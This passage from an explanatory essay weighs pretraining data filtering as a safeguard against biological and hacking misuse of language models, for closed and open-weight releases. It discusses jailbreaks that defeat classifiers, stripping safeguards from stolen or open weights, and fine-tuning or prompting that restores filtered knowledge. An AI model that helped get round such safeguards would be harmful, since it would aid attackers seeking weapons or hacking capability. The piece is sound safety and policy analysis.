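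A list of scientific terms is less likely to single out a dialect, but it can still affect some places more than others. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist includes *Aedes albopictus*, a mosquito that spreads dengue. Filtering on such terms could remove more health information about countries where dengue is common.

Finally, a developer has to decide what counts as hazardous before the expensive training begins, and texts written later may contain dangers that nobody had in mind when designing the filter. For example, web pages now include detailed accounts of the attack on Hugging Face, and someone writing a blocklist before the attack would have had no reason to include it. In informal notes, O'Brien (2026), a lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, raises the concern that future models will learn from these accounts, though it is unclear how much a misaligned model would gain from them.

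### Finer filters

Some of these losses come from crude filters and are avoidable. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier as well as the blocklist throughout training, the model scored 25.7% on the cloze test of hazardous biology, compared with 24.4% for the blocklist alone, a difference within sampling error. Its MMLU score was slightly higher, at 43.9% instead of 43.2%. Much of the harmless text that the blocklist deleted therefore probably did not need to be removed, at least for models this size.

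Filtering individual tokens can be even more precise, as Rathi and Radford found with medicine. But precision can't help when the same fact has both beneficial and harmful uses. A method for growing a virus may be necessary for making a vaccine and useful for making a weapon, so even with a perfect classifier, developers would have to choose whether to keep it or remove it.

### Access for approved users

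A developer can keep a subject out of the public model and still offer it to people with a good reason to use it. One way is to teach a copy of the filtered model the missing subject, then put both versions through post-training. If the removed text were 8% of the corpus, the extra pretraining for a model like Beam would cost about $0.9 million in the illustrative budget. A second full round of reinforcement learning would cost $28 million, so most of the added cost would come after pretraining. Isolation methods such as GRAM avoid some of that cost by producing both versions from one training run.

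A closed model could instead draw on a database of dual-use papers that only trusted users can access, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Suppose an approved virologist asks why a vaccine strain grows poorly. The system checks the account, searches the database and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Someone without approval who asks the same question gets an answer based only on the model's filtered training data. The provider can add new papers or withdraw a person's access the same day, without changing the weights.

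The open-book test suggests that this could work, but research is harder than answering questions about one abstract. A scientist may need the model to connect dozens of papers or suggest an idea that no single paper contains, and a model not trained on the field might miss what an expert would notice. The arrangement would probably work better for looking up a known method than for planning a new experiment.

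Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, includes managed access in a wider strategy against biological attacks, alongside screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for misuse and responding quickly to an attack. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) presents these measures as ways to make a weapon harder to build, since any one of them can fail. Managed access also requires someone to decide who qualifies, which can disadvantage some legitimate users. A university virologist could probably prove a legitimate purpose more easily than an independent researcher or a doctor in a small clinic.

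Once the weights of a filtered model are released, the developer can't control who gives the model the information that was filtered out. Anyone who downloads the model can connect it to their own collection of papers. The developer can still keep a more capable version behind an interface for approved users.

### Whether closed models need filtering

Anthropic has published research on both filtering pretraining data and the main alternative for closed models, screening the model's inputs and outputs. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that resist universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards on many different questions. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. An updated version was about as robust in synthetic tests and raised the refusal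 rate by only 0.38%.

The filter that Chen and colleagues tested left most of the model's measured knowledge of weapons in place, and a stricter one would have started to damage its knowledge of chemistry and biology. A provider that finds a new jailbreak can also retrain a classifier much more quickly than it can pretrain a model.

The argument against filtering closed models gets stronger when the model can search the web. Even a perfect filter, which removed all knowledge of a dangerous subject from the weights and did no other damage, would not stop the model from looking the subject up. To prevent that, the provider would have to monitor the model's tool use or train it not to misuse its tools. If those safeguards work, they should also work on a model that already knows the subject, so the filter seems to add nothing.

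This reasoning assumes that the other safeguards always work, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. If monitoring missed one dangerous conversation in a hundred, and a filter left the model unable to help in half of those, the filter would halve the remaining risk. The benefit is smaller if the model can search for the missing facts, although the search also gives the monitor another chance to detect the danger.

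Filtering also protects against some failures that monitoring can't. If someone steals the weights of a closed model, they can switch off its classifiers but still have to teach it whatever the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues add that resistance to tampering would be strong evidence that a closed model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer could use this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Failing to get dangerous answers with ordinary prompts is much weaker evidence, because a better prompt might succeed.

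A recent incident gives some support to each side. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because it controlled the model. But monitoring found the misuse after it had begun, and a model with less of the relevant knowledge might have been less useful to those people.

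For closed models, filtering is one of several safeguards, and its value depends on how much legitimate scientific knowledge the model loses. Removing large parts of biology from a model that serves many scientists seems harder to justify than filtering a few narrow subjects with little peaceful use, at least while monitoring works reasonably well.

### Why open models are different

The other layers of protection mostly disappear when a developer releases the weights. EleutherAI writes in its post on *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only if all use of the model goes through interfaces the developer monitors. Guerra's team at RAND recently found that open models were nearly as capable as the best models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and fairly trivial. Filtering may therefore be the only safeguard that still takes real effort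 to undo.

Anthropic's leadership also seems more interested in such methods for open models. AE Studio (2026), which worked with Anthropic on GRAM, issued a press release quoting a July post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The post cites their modular training research as potentially promising for making open-weight models safer. AE Studio has an interest in publicising this, and Amodei also wrote that testing should determine whether open models pose an increased risk.

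O'Brien now worries that *Deep Ignorance* made filtering look better than it is, because an attacker can fine-tune the model or put the missing information in the prompt. In 2025, he thought the prompt was a minor weakness, since people who can find a paper can read it themselves. By autumn 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him enormously even though he can write code himself. A capable agent with the right papers could likewise help someone who already has access to them. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models improve, and he wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt.

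The benefit of filtering also depends on other developers, because an attacker has no reason to retrain a filtered model if an equally good unfiltered one is available. Reflection AI judged Beam partly by whether it would add to the risk from comparable open models. On the text-only part of a test of practical virology, Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts, but GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% and Inkling 55.5%. By this standard, filtering virology out of Beam alone would achieve little. But if every developer reasons this way, none has much incentive to start. The benefit would come when the developers of all the strongest open models filtered out the same subject, while each developer would face the drawbacks immediately.

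### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't judge whether a filter's benefits outweigh its drawbacks without knowing what it removed. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned efforts to filter harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they measured success.

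Anthropic's published experiment with weapons data is more informative, but customers can't learn from it how the company filters the data for the Claude models it sells.

In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The model could browse the web during the biology training, so the attack combined fine-tuning with web access, the two main ways around a filter. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High level of biological risk. This is useful evidence about the August 2025 release, but it doesn't show how much any filtering contributed, and later attackers may have better data and methods.

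Beam's report is much newer. It describes safety post-training in detail, including the 1:5 ratio of harmless to harmful tasks in reinforcement learning, but covers safety filtering in pretraining in only one paragraph. Reflection AI removed duplicates, some categories of personal data, and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content, and it plans to add filters for individual harms. The paragraph gives no amounts, thresholds or error rates. These measures may protect privacy, but they don't target the biological or cyber knowledge that most research on tamper resistance focuses on.

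While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI found material about hacking in its midtraining data and reinforcement learning tasks and removed it from both, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot reported that the model scored 81.0% on its internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody has independently verified the results and that the new model still outperformed its predecessor.

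Moonshot's approach avoids repeating pretraining, but it may achieve less. Rathi and Radford's models gained much less protection when filtering started late, and a model that still scores 81% clearly retains a great deal of knowledge about hacking. The published scores don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the rest.

Some developers make more cautious claims. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence as a research question, and proposes releasing models in stages while defences improve. Other developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). A developer that does this should have to show that the filtering works.

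Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a full list of removed documents would show attackers what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they removed but published their filtering code, the models, the share of documents removed and the results of their attacks. A company could at least report the subjects it filtered, the amount it removed, the filter's error rates on labelled examples, and how a filtered and an unfiltered model compare before and after fine-tuning. If training a second large model would cost too much, it could make that comparison with smaller ones.
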